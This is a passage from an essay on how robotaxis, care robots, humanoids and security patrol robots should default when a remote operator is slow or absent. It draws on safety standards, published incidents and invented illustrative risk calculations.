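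The update for power cuts does not cover other events that can stop many cars at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes cars that blocked traffic in San Francisco over the holiday after running out of charge, which a remote operator's advice can't fix. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported in November that Waymo had suspended its service again after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Neither account mentions a backlog of requests, but both show that one event can disable many cars in the same city. A company can't write a special rule for every such event in advance.

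A more general solution is for the cars to respond to the expected wait for an operator. If it rises above a limit, they could stop asking minor questions, avoid the affected streets, or park before reaching the next junction. The company could also suspend new trips automatically at that point.

### Decisions that can wait for a person

Waymo acknowledges that remote assistance is not designed to help avoid collisions. Braking for a pedestrian, swerving, correcting a failed steering motor and stopping after an impact all have deadlines of a few seconds or less, so the car has to do them alone. An answer that takes 8.4 seconds comes too late for any of them, and eliminating the network latency would not make it fast enough.

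A collision in Santa Monica shows how a car can make the urgent decision to stop and leave a remote operator to decide when to move it, which requires knowing whether anybody is still in the way. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked by itself but hit a student, who had minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. An agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

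A decision can wait if the car is stopped where waiting adds little risk. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a car standing in a city lane adds about 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ to the total risk each minute, counting both collisions and delays to emergency vehicles. If an operator's confirmation would reduce the risk of crossing a dark junction by 10⁻⁶, waiting is worthwhile only if the answer comes within about 11 seconds. It is reasonable to expect an answer that fast on an ordinary day, but a wait of 2.3 minutes would add about 12 times as much risk as the confirmation removes. The car could wait much longer at the kerb, where it obstructs nobody.

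Asking also helps only if the operator can interpret the situation better than the robot can. An operator is likely to understand a hand-written detour sign better than the software does, but mud on the camera blocks the operator's view too.

Every request should therefore have a time limit and a default for when the limit passes. The right default depends on the question.

| Question | What the car does while waiting | What it does if nobody answers |
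|---|---|---|
| Is the shape in the lane a person? | Brakes | Stops before reaching it |
| Is the school bus loading? | Stays stopped | Stays until the stop arms fold in |
| Are the traffic lights dark? | Waits at the line for about ten seconds | Crosses as at a four-way stop, or turns off and parks |
| Which way leads around the roadworks? | Waits at the side of the road | Takes another route |
| Is anybody under the car? | Stays still | Stays still until somebody can look |

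The last default may need an exception, as described earlier, when the car is blocking an ambulance.

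## Care robots that lift, support and watch over people

A care robot often can't wait for a remote operator, as a car parked at the kerb usually can, because the person at risk may be lying in its arms or on the floor in front of it. Its designers need defaults for when something goes wrong while the robot is touching somebody, and for when the robot detects signs that somebody may need help, perhaps after a fall, and has to decide whether to call for it.

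### When a protective stop hurts someone

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for these robots. Its current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. It has separate requirements for stopping, stability, speed and force. Because hazards differ so much between robots, the standard lets manufacturers use other protective measures, chosen through a risk assessment. ISO (2019) provides examples of such assessments.

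An automatic protective stop can cause an injury when somebody depends on the robot's movement. Suppose a robotic walker is moving at 0.8 m/s with a man leaning on its handles. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it stops within 8 centimetres and he may fall forward over it. Braking at 0.5 m/s² takes 64 centimetres, which he can probably follow. But if he stumbles and throws his weight onto the handles, the wheels should lock at once, because a walker that rolls away cannot support him. The walker needs both a gentle stop and a hard one, and force sensors in the handles to detect which one he needs.

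If a robot's arm is pressing a patient's wrist against a bed rail, stopping the arm in place keeps up the pressure. Cutting the power may not free the wrist, because brakes may lock the joints. The robot has to back away a little, or a carer has to be able to push the arm aside. A draft of the standard's next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has a section on moving a robot in an emergency. Another section covers loss of power in worn robots, which could let the wearer's knees buckle.

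In June 2026 ISO listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition still applied. Neither edition covers medical robots. The 2024 draft also drops the clauses on robots that carry people and sets no requirements for transporting them. A robot that lifts a patient from a bed into a wheelchair could easily fall outside the standard, even though a badly chosen stop matters most for this kind of care robot.

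### A lift interrupted halfway

Suppose a robot is lifting a 70 kg woman from her bed into a wheelchair, and she cries out and twists when she is 40 cm above the mattress. The robot can hold her where she is, lower her, or complete the transfer.

| Default | Power needed | What the robot must sense | When it is a bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | None if brakes lock the joints, otherwise continuous motor power | Whether she is slipping | She is slipping, or the grip itself is hurting her |
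| Lower | Little, but brakes or motors must control the speed | What is beneath her, and where her arms and legs are | There is only floor beneath her, or a limb is in the way |
| Complete | Full motor power for several seconds | Everything needed for a normal transfer | The fault affects the arms or sensors, or she is resisting |

A small backup battery could probably supply enough energy for any of the three. If the whole robot draws 500 watts, 15 more seconds of lifting takes about 2 watt-hours, less than a phone battery stores. Sensing is harder, because a robot with a failed camera may be strong enough to lower her but unable to tell whether her foot is under its arm.

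If she is slipping and will fall in two seconds, lowering her at 0.2 m/s gets her to the mattress just in time. At 0.1 m/s she is still 20 centimetres up when she slips, but she falls half as far as she would if the robot had held her still. If she was only startled, lowering her means the robot has to lift her again. By the threshold formula, even a small chance that she is slipping justifies lowering her while the bed is underneath, as long as the robot can tell that nothing is in the way.

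Near the end of the movement, completing the transfer is better for the same reason. The choice is harder midway between the bed and the chair, where the robot has reason to hold its position if its grip is secure, but to move to the nearer surface if its grip is failing. A carer can shorten the gap by parking the wheelchair against the bed before the lift starts. The robot could also keep a path to the bed or the chair ready throughout, much as Pek and Althoff's car does with an emergency trajectory, and not begin a lift without one.

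IEC 63310, a standard on robots for assisted living, recommends that robots which help people move about, other than worn or wheeled ones, be able to finish their intended tasks (quoted in Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*). This weighs against stopping by default, but a robot also needs a fallback for when it can't finish. Many electric patient hoists have a manual release that lets a carer lower the patient after a power failure, and a lifting robot should have one too.

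### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A robot that balances on two legs can't safely switch off while standing, because it could collapse. In a report by a study group on humanoids at the IEEE, an engineering association, Prather and Keller warn that a collapsing humanoid could trap a toddler or an older person underneath. The average humanoid in their data is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kg. Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem, because engineers have to assume that a locked pose is unstable.

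Siemens researchers call this the "fail-passive gap". In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a small factory cell where a Unitree G1 humanoid moved a one-inch cube between two workstations. If anyone crossed a light curtain on the open side, a safety controller wirelessly commanded the robot to stop, and it came to a balanced standstill with its motors on.

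Engineers can calculate how often most parts of that chain will fail. In a conventional Siemens emergency stop, that includes the last step, where two monitored switches cut the power. The switches have about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. In the humanoid, the last step is the robot's own balancing software, and nobody has established a failure rate for it.

Stopping a walking humanoid too abruptly can also knock it over. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. Ding and colleagues measured stops that took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, and estimated a worst case of about 1.1 seconds from detection to standstill. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed the relevant standard assumes, covers about 1.8 metres in that time. A factory can place the light curtain that triggers the stop far enough away to allow for this, but a care robot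 helping somebody out of bed is already touching them, so no separation distance can protect them.

The researchers also cut the robot's connection in four ways, three times each. In all twelve trials, it came to a stable stop in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, and the robot wasn't carrying a person.

Another approach is to predict whether a robot could stop safely if it had to. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, recorded a G1 at work and used a simulator to test what would happen if it stopped at many different moments. They trained a neural network on the results to estimate the chance that the robot could stop safely from its current state. The network can trigger a stop before that chance gets too low.

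On five new runs with the real robot, the network missed 5.9% of the unsafe states and raised false alarms in 30% of the safe ones. In simulation, the most cautious setting missed 0.6% of unsafe states but raised false alarms in 38% of safe ones.

Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, a recognised industrial safety level. This claim is too strong because the figure comes from simulated states in one task. Ding and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, are more careful and write that a learned monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

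The stopping posture matters even more for care robots, because one that moved its arms to a preset position while holding a person would drop them. Sun and colleagues' robot stops upright, with its arms in a preset position. In their simulations, unsafe stops typically happened when the robot's feet were still and its upper body hit something on the way to that posture. The stopping software did not account for the robot's surroundings.

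### Crouching or sitting down as a stop

Crouching makes a fall less violent because it lowers the robot's centre of mass. If a 66 kg robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, toppling to the floor releases up to about 580 joules. From a crouch, with the centre of mass at 0.5 metres, it releases about 320 joules, which could still injure a frail person. Holding a crouch also takes power, because the motors have to keep the bent knees from folding. The robot therefore needs to sit or kneel in a pose that is stable without power before it switches off.

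All of this takes time, clear floor and working balance. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a default for when these are lacking. Its software estimates whether a safe stop is still feasible and, if not, switches to damping, in which the motors resist movement so that the robot sinks instead of dropping. That is a sensible last resort for a robot alone in a warehouse, but a robot holding a patient would take the patient down with it. For lifting people, a wide wheeled base with brakes is the better design for now, because it can stay upright without power.

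Standards for balancing robots are still being developed. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft in June 2026. According to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication in 2028. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

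For other settings, the draft refers readers to ISO 13482. But Prather and Keller found that under ISO 13482, designers need only minimise instability, and that the standard relies on wheelchair stability tests, which don't cover machines that balance themselves. The 2024 draft of the new edition of ISO 13482 may narrow this gap, since it has sections on instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision.

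The IEEE study group recommends first developing ways to measure stability, then using them to set safety limits. It wants people to keep gaining experience with humanoids in the meantime, but with an accepted safety standard in place before the robots work around the public or untrained people. That condition should keep humanoids out of home care until the standard exists, because the person next to the robot is untrained and may be unable to get out of its way.

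Most humanoids are far from doing this work. Manufacturers sold about 7,000 full-size ones in 2025, according to an industry federation's figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Most of their uses were specialised, and many required a remote operator. The stopping experiments above used prototypes handling small objects, so they provide little evidence about a robot holding a patient's weight.

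### Calling for help unless the person cancels

A device that detects a possible fall can't always tell whether the person needs help. The usual solution is a timed default, in which the device asks the person, waits for a set time, and calls for help unless they cancel. If an Apple Watch detects an apparent fall and the wearer then stays still for about a minute, it sounds a 30-second countdown and calls the emergency services unless the wearer stops it. A robot can do more during the wait, such as driving to the person, asking aloud whether they need help, or turning on a light.

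A longer wait keeps an injured person on the floor longer but gives more time to cancel a false alarm. Suppose that each year a device detects one real fall that leaves the person unable to respond, and raises 52 false signals, for example when somebody sits down heavily. The table assigns 1 point of harm to each minute of delay after the real fall and 5 points to each false call to a daughter at work. In the next column, delay is ten times as harmful, as it might be for somebody who takes blood thinners. In the last column, an operator answers first and speaks to the person through the device, so a false call counts as only 1 point. All the inputs are invented.

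| Wait (minutes) | False signals not cancelled | False calls a year | Penalty, call to daughter | Penalty, delay ten times as harmful | Penalty, call to operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 52 | 260 | 260 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10.4 | 52.5 | 57 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 10% | 5.2 | 27 | 36 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 5% | 2.6 | 15 | 33 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 3% | 1.6 | 12.8 | 57.8 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 1.3 | 16.5 | 106.5 | 11.3 |

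Of the waits listed, five minutes is best when the daughter takes the calls, and two minutes is best in the other two cases. A better detector would justify a shorter wait. With only six false signals a year and delay ten times as harmful, half a minute is best. Using the same countdown for every customer is therefore a poor design, though a manufacturer may prefer it because it is easier to explain.

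The countdown is also a small part of the time a person spends on the floor. If an operator answers in one minute and a neighbour with a key arrives 30 minutes later, cutting the countdown from two minutes to one shortens the total from 33 minutes to 32. A key safe by the front door might save more time than any change to the software. A family choosing such a service should ask how long helpers take to arrive, including at night, as well as how quickly the operator answers.

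### Falls that the device misses

The countdown doesn't start if the sensor misses the fall. A watch may be on its charger, a camera may not cover the bathroom, and somebody who slides slowly off a chair may not produce the sudden jolt that triggers the software. Developers often test detectors on young volunteers who fall deliberately onto mats, so the devices may detect a smaller share of falls among frail people at home than they did in tests.

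Missed falls can matter far more than how long the robot waits before acting. Suppose a sensor misses one fall in five, and the only other safeguard is a daily visit. Somebody who falls at a random time and can't get up waits 12 hours on average for that visit, so missed falls add an average of 2.4 hours of delay per fall (0.2 × 12). If the robot also checks on the person every four hours, the average added delay drops to 24 minutes. Checks at night could wake the person, but a motion sensor or a pressure mat under the mattress could do some of them silently.

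Cancelling an alarm can also be a mistake. Someone with a head injury may say "I'm fine" out of habit or confusion. The robot could look for evidence that the answer is true, such as the person getting up, and ask again after a few minutes if it sees none.

If a robot detects that a man may have missed a tablet, it should by default ask him whether he took it, record his answer and tell a carer if the matter is still unclear. His doctor or pharmacist may give other instructions. Without them, the robot should not offer the tablet again, because he may have taken it from another box, and a second dose of some drugs is more dangerous than a missed one. The robot can report a missed vitamin at the carer's next visit, but a missed dose of insulin or epilepsy medicine may need a call within hours.

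### When the person refuses help

Suppose a woman of 84 has slipped to the kitchen floor. She is awake, and tells the robot not to call anyone.

The case for calling anyway is that the robot can't examine her. She may have a broken hip or be more confused than she sounds, and many people play down an injury to avoid being a nuisance. An untreated injury could kill her, whereas an unnecessary call wastes an hour of somebody's time.

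The case for obeying her is that adults are entitled to take risks. English law, for example, presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision alone does not disprove this. She may also have good reasons, such as a concern that each reported fall could strengthen her family's argument for moving her to a care home. If the robot reports everything, she may hide her falls or switch it off, and then it can't help her when she is unconscious.

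Monitoring can force a choice between safety and privacy even before anything has gone wrong. A bathroom camera would detect some falls that a fall-detecting watch misses, but the person being cared for would have to undress in front of it every day. Prather and Keller warn that constant sensing could turn humanoids into surveillance tools, and that a lifelike appearance leads people to expect more understanding than the machine has. Someone who believes that a care robot understands her condition may rely on its judgement when she should be calling a doctor.

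Research has concentrated on matters other than the choice of default actions. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or with ethical and social questions.

Regulators are starting to consider consent. On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced plans for a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoids, the state news agency Xinhua reported (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The standard would require humanoids to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact and to protect privacy automatically in private settings. The ministry is also inviting comments on plans for eight other mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety. These are still proposals to write standards, and the comment period runs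 only from 3 to 9 December.

Asking for confirmation before contact is a good rule when a robot washes or lifts someone who is awake. The rule needs an exception for a person who is unconscious in a smoke-filled room, and Zhou and Zhang mention none. It also needs to cover consent withdrawn partway through. If someone says "stop" while being lifted, the robot can't let go. It should take the person to the nearest safe surface, and explain before the lift that it will respond to "stop" this way.

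If a woman on her kitchen floor refuses to be lifted, the robot should never lift her, because touching her against her will is a serious act that nobody can undo. A phone call is a smaller intrusion, and the person who answers can talk to her and decide that no visit is necessary. While she is well, she can decide in advance whether the robot may call, whom it calls first, how long it waits, which rooms it may watch, and whether it may call despite her refusal if she can't get up.

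Without such instructions, the robot should normally accept a clear refusal from someone who is alert and moving, and should ask again later. It should not treat silence as a refusal, and should call someone if the person doesn't answer.

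## Security robots that must judge people

A security robot mostly meets strangers, who have had no chance to decide in advance when it may film them or call someone. It often can't tell whether a stranger is a threat, needs help or is waiting for a lift. A wheeled patrol robot can usually stand still without hurting anyone, so the main defaults to choose are whom it alerts, what it says and how long it waits.

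### What patrol robots do now

The K5, from the Californian company Knightscope, has featured in most of the well-known incidents. According to Donaldson's *Knightscope K5 robot*, a profile based largely on the company's account, it weighs 191 kg and has a top speed of 3 mph (4.8 km/h). It films in all directions, streams the video and alerts staff to people in restricted areas. It can play recorded messages or read out text that a supervisor types, and it has a horn and strobe lights. Clients can order it to sound an alarm or park.

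After that, a person has to act. A Knightscope executive explained in eWeek's *New Robots Designed to Patrol Routes Security Guards Shun* that a client must assign somebody to receive the alerts and respond. Police clients can route the video to emergency dispatchers or officers, and private clients who can't watch all night can use Knightscope's analysts.

Staff can also send the robot towards an incident. Knightscope claims that its gunshot detectors, which are separate from the robot, locate a shot to within 2 metres in under 2 seconds. But the K5 takes about 75 seconds to cover 100 metres at top speed.

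Other patrol robots have similar defaults. Knightscope (2025) says its larger K7 watches, listens, patrols and relays information. A police robot in Goyang, South Korea, sends its video to the local police control room. In Salem, Oregon, three robots called Daxbots photographed vehicles that broke a car park's rules and shared data with the police.

Another Daxbot, in Tempe, Arizona, ordered a visitor to "leave the premises". The visitor later told Proof News that the robots had stopped giving this order and instead paused in front of him, then moved on slowly (404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*).

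### Why "observe and report" is the usual default

Software is poor at judging what people are doing. Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who called for regulation of remote operations, told Proof News that AI cannot handle the ambiguous situations that guards and police face daily. As with emergency braking, real incidents are so rare that most alerts from even a good detector would be false. A guard can dismiss a false alert in seconds, but if the robot acts on one and injures someone, it can't undo the injury.

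The robot also has no authority over anybody. Knightscope's *The Autonomous Security Force* argues that a machine can't make the important judgement calls or hold the authority to act. Knightscope has had a commercial reason to argue this since it bought a security guard company in 2026, but the argument is still sound.

Recording can also cause harm, mostly to people who have done nothing wrong. According to MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*, police in Huntington Park, California, promoted their robot's ability to blacklist people. If a robot wrongly matches a passer-by to such a list, an "observe and report" default can bring the police to an innocent person.

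The default works best when the evidence is still useful hours later. Police in DeKalb County, Georgia, monitor incidents through robots owned by private businesses. WSB-TV's *DeKalb County Police use security robots to assist in murder investigations* (2026) credits the robots with helping to catch a murder suspect. But video of someone bleeding or choking does little good unless a person sees it immediately.

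### The button in Huntington Park

NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) describes how Cogo Guebara tried to get help from a K5 robot in Huntington Park when a fight broke out in the car park. She ran to the robot, which had "POLICE" written on its body, and pressed its emergency button repeatedly. It played the message "step out of the way". She crouched in front of its camera in case it needed to see her face, but this didn't work either.

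Her companion dialled 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, an ambulance crew took away a woman with a bleeding head. The robot had continued along its route, pausing now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean.

The police chief, Cosme Lozano, said the button was not yet connected to his department. Calls went to Knightscope, and only Knightscope could see the live video. The park had no sign explaining this because the department did not want to advertise features that weren't working. NBC News does not report how long Guebara spent at the robot before her companion called, so the effect of the delay is unknown.

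A strip of tape over the button would have prevented the mistake, but Knightscope had a reason not to explain the robot's limits. One of its executives confirmed to NBC News that public uncertainty about what the robots can do helps them deter crime. That uncertainty can also lead an injured person to overestimate the robot, which can delay help by several minutes. A label that explains only the help button would solve most of this problem, since a thief would still not know what the cameras can do.

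Donaldson reports that the K5's button now calls a number the client chooses. The same failure could therefore happen again if a client chooses a number that nobody answers at night.

When staff are close by, the default can work well. In 2017 a man attacked a K5 in Knightscope's own car park. Its alarms sounded, and employees came out and detained him until the police arrived, according to the company's account in Fortune (2017).

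### The child at the shopping centre

In July 2016 a K5 collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. His mother, Tiffany Teng, said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down, kept moving and ran over his right foot. The foot swelled but was not broken, according to *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016).

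Knightscope gave a different account in KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*. The company said the robot's video showed the boy running towards it, and that the robot veered away and stopped before he ran into it and fell. The company had no record of a motor fault or of the vibration it would expect if the robot had run over someone. Teng called this "totally not true" and said she had pushed against the robot to stop it. The shopping centre took its robots off patrol.

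The published evidence doesn't show who was right. The robot's cameras may not have covered the ground beside its wheels, and a toddler's foot might not shake a machine of about 136 kg (300 lb) enough to register. As in the Cruise crash, the company relied on sensors that may have missed the person they were supposed to detect. Knightscope described this as its first reported injury in 25,000 miles, but one injury is not enough to estimate a rate.

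Patrol robots still have trouble with low objects. On 28 September 2026 the Goyang robot hit a folding table and broke about 20 flowerpots because it had not recognised the lower part of the table as an obstacle (김, 2026, *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'*). A patrol robot should stop on any contact, as a self-driving car in a city should, and it has less reason than a car to move again before someone has checked the scene.

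### What cancelled contracts can show

Proof News found at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Some were short trials, and cancelled contracts are more likely to make the news, so the share that ended is not a failure rate.

San Antonio's airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024 and turned down a one-year, $21,000 lease. A spokesperson explained that the robot did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. Dublin, Ohio, retired its K5 after nearly ten months. The robot had identified no criminal incidents and contributed to no arrests (Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*).

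A robot that reports no crimes may have deterred them, missed them or patrolled a park where there were none. Huntington Park's police chief said crime had fallen where the robot patrolled, but he had no comparison with a similar park. In Salem, complaints about the car park were "drastically down" after the robots left, and the police could not tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming measures were responsible.

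Neither 404 Media nor Donaldson's profile gives figures for missed incidents, false alerts or the time until a person responded. Buyers could get these figures cheaply. For example, a guard could lie down on the robot's route on random nights and time how long it takes somebody to speak to him.

### A person lying by a locked door

Suppose a robot on patrol at 2 am detects a person 60 metres away, lying still beside the locked back door of an office. The person may be asleep, drunk, having a stroke, in cardiac arrest or working on the lock.

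In cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth for each minute without chest compressions. Doctors can generally give clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke only within four and a half hours of its onset, and the time of onset is unknown here. A burglar might be inside in a few minutes, but the loss would be mostly property. A person who is asleep and warm needs nothing. The robot should therefore plan for the medical emergency first.

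The robot takes 45 seconds to reach the person. If it then spends 20 seconds asking twice whether the person needs help, and only then alerts an operator who takes a minute to respond, nobody calls an ambulance until 125 seconds after the robot detected the person. If it alerts the operator as soon as it detects the person, the operator is already watching when the second question goes unanswered, and can call after 65 seconds. An ambulance that takes another eight minutes will probably still be too late for a cardiac arrest, so the operator should also send the nearest guard, with a defibrillator if the building has one.

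Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* describes a student project with a similar sequence. When the system flags a person who is lying down, loitering or trespassing, it sends the robot and shows the robot's video to an officer. The officer confirms the emergency and notifies the police, or dismisses it as a false alarm. Any such system needs a time limit, like a fall detector's, so that the robot calls for help itself if the operators are too busy to respond.

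The possible responses differ in whom they harm.

| Response | If the person is ill | If the person is harmless | If the person is breaking in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Nobody comes, perhaps until morning | No harm | The break-in continues |
| Order them to leave | Wastes time, as they may be unable to move | Frightens them or sends them into the cold | They may leave |
| Ask if they need help | Takes seconds, and silence is a warning sign | Wakes them | They may leave |
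| Block their way | May obstruct the ambulance crew | Traps them, and they may get hurt pushing past | May start a fight |
| Call an ambulance | Brings the right help | Wastes a crew's time | Wastes a crew's time |
| Call the police | Brings help, but perhaps not medical help | May lead to a search, an arrest or an injury | May stop the break-in |

Suppose that of 1,000 people found like this, 50 are ill, 20 are breaking in and 930 are harmless. (All numbers in this example are invented.) If missing an emergency is 200 times as bad as calling an ambulance needlessly, the threshold for calling one is about a 0.5% chance of illness. The chance is 5% before the robot asks anything. If 90% of the ill people and 30% of the others don't answer, it rises to about 14% for a person who stays silent. Counting harm from acting as ten times worse than harm from not acting would raise the threshold to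 just under 5%, which is still below both figures, so the robot should get an ambulance called.

Calling the police is harder to justify. If the robot called them every time, 930 harmless people would face officers who expected a burglar. If one in 500 of those meetings ended in an injury or a wrongful arrest, about two people would be seriously harmed. An operator who correctly dismissed 90% of the harmless cases would cut that number to about 0.2. But if the same operator mistook one ill person in 20 for a sleeper, two or three people would get no help. The operator should therefore dismiss an alert only after the person has answered or got up, and call the police only when there is evidence of a crime, such as a tool in the lock.

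Calling an unnecessary ambulance does very little harm to the person on the ground, who also benefits if the call was right. When a robot calls the police about a suspected burglary, the building's owner gets most of the benefit while the stranger bears most of the risk. An owner who alone decides how sure the robot must be before calling will probably set the threshold too low.

If the person gets up and walks away, the robot should let them go. The K5's top speed is about walking pace, so it can't keep up with a thief who runs, and following people who walk away would mostly frighten innocent ones.

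### When a drone loses its link

A security drone can reach an alarm faster than a wheeled robot, but it can't stop safely wherever it is. If its radio link fails, it has to hover, return to base or land without further instructions.

| Action | Suits | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Short interruptions, such as passing behind a building | The battery is low, or a rescue helicopter is approaching |
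| Return | Open sites with known obstacles | There is a roof or bridge overhead, or the route crosses a crowd |
| Land | Indoor spaces and empty ground | There are people, traffic or water below |

Many drones combine these actions, for example by hovering briefly in case the link recovers and then climbing to a preset height to fly home. The right default can change during a flight, because how long a drone can hover and still get home depends on its battery and the wind. A drone that flies at 10 m/s needs 150 seconds to return from 1.5 km away in still air, but 375 seconds against a 6 m/s wind. With five minutes of battery left, it could hover for a while on a calm night, but in that wind it would have to land somewhere on the way home.

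US rules for small drones leave this choice to the pilot, who is responsible for the consequences of a lost link (eCFR's *Part 107*, 2016). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the drone must pose "no undue hazard" to people, other aircraft or property if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. Before take-off, the pilot must also check the control link, assess where people are on the ground and brief everyone taking part on contingency procedures (Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.49 Preflight familiarization, inspection, and actions for aircraft operation*). A pilot who flies under a motorway bridge with the drone still on its factory setting of "return" could easily break the rule.

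The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed separate rules, called Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Operators would need approval for each area they fly in, a hazard assessment before each flight and robust communications coverage, particularly because links can be lost, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

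If a drone was filming the person by the door and then flies home, the operator should treat the loss of video as a reason to send someone, because nobody can see whether the person is still breathing.

### Keeping force with a person

Knightscope does not arm its robots. Its chief executive, William Santana Li, told Donaldson that arming them is a "bright red line" he will not cross, because tasing or shooting people would destroy trust in the technology. A later chief executive could change this policy.

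In late November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a policy that would have let police kill with remote-controlled robots carrying explosives in extreme cases. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later, banned such use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Police in Dallas had already used a robot this way in 2016, to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. The San Francisco dispute was about killing by remote control, with a person making the decision, as in Dallas. Letting a robot use force on its own judgement would be a bigger step.

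The argument for letting a robot use force without an officer's approval is speed. A gunman can kill several people in the minute it takes an officer to look at a screen and decide. But such attacks are so rare that even a very accurate robot's uses of force would mostly be mistakes. If 1,000 armed robots each met 100 people a night and mistook one harmless person in a million for an attacker, they would attack an innocent person about every ten days.

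The usual justification for quick force, that a guard who hesitates may die, is also weaker for a robot. The robot may only need repairs, so it can wait for better evidence. Meanwhile, it can sound an alarm, light up the scene, unlock an exit or connect an officer by loudspeaker, none of which injures a bystander if the robot is wrong. These measures will not always be enough, and sometimes people will die who might have lived if the robot had used force at once.

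The same rule should apply to blocking someone's way, although that seems milder. A 191 kg machine parked across the only exit confines whoever is inside. If a person wants to get past, the robot should move aside and keep recording, even if that lets a thief escape.
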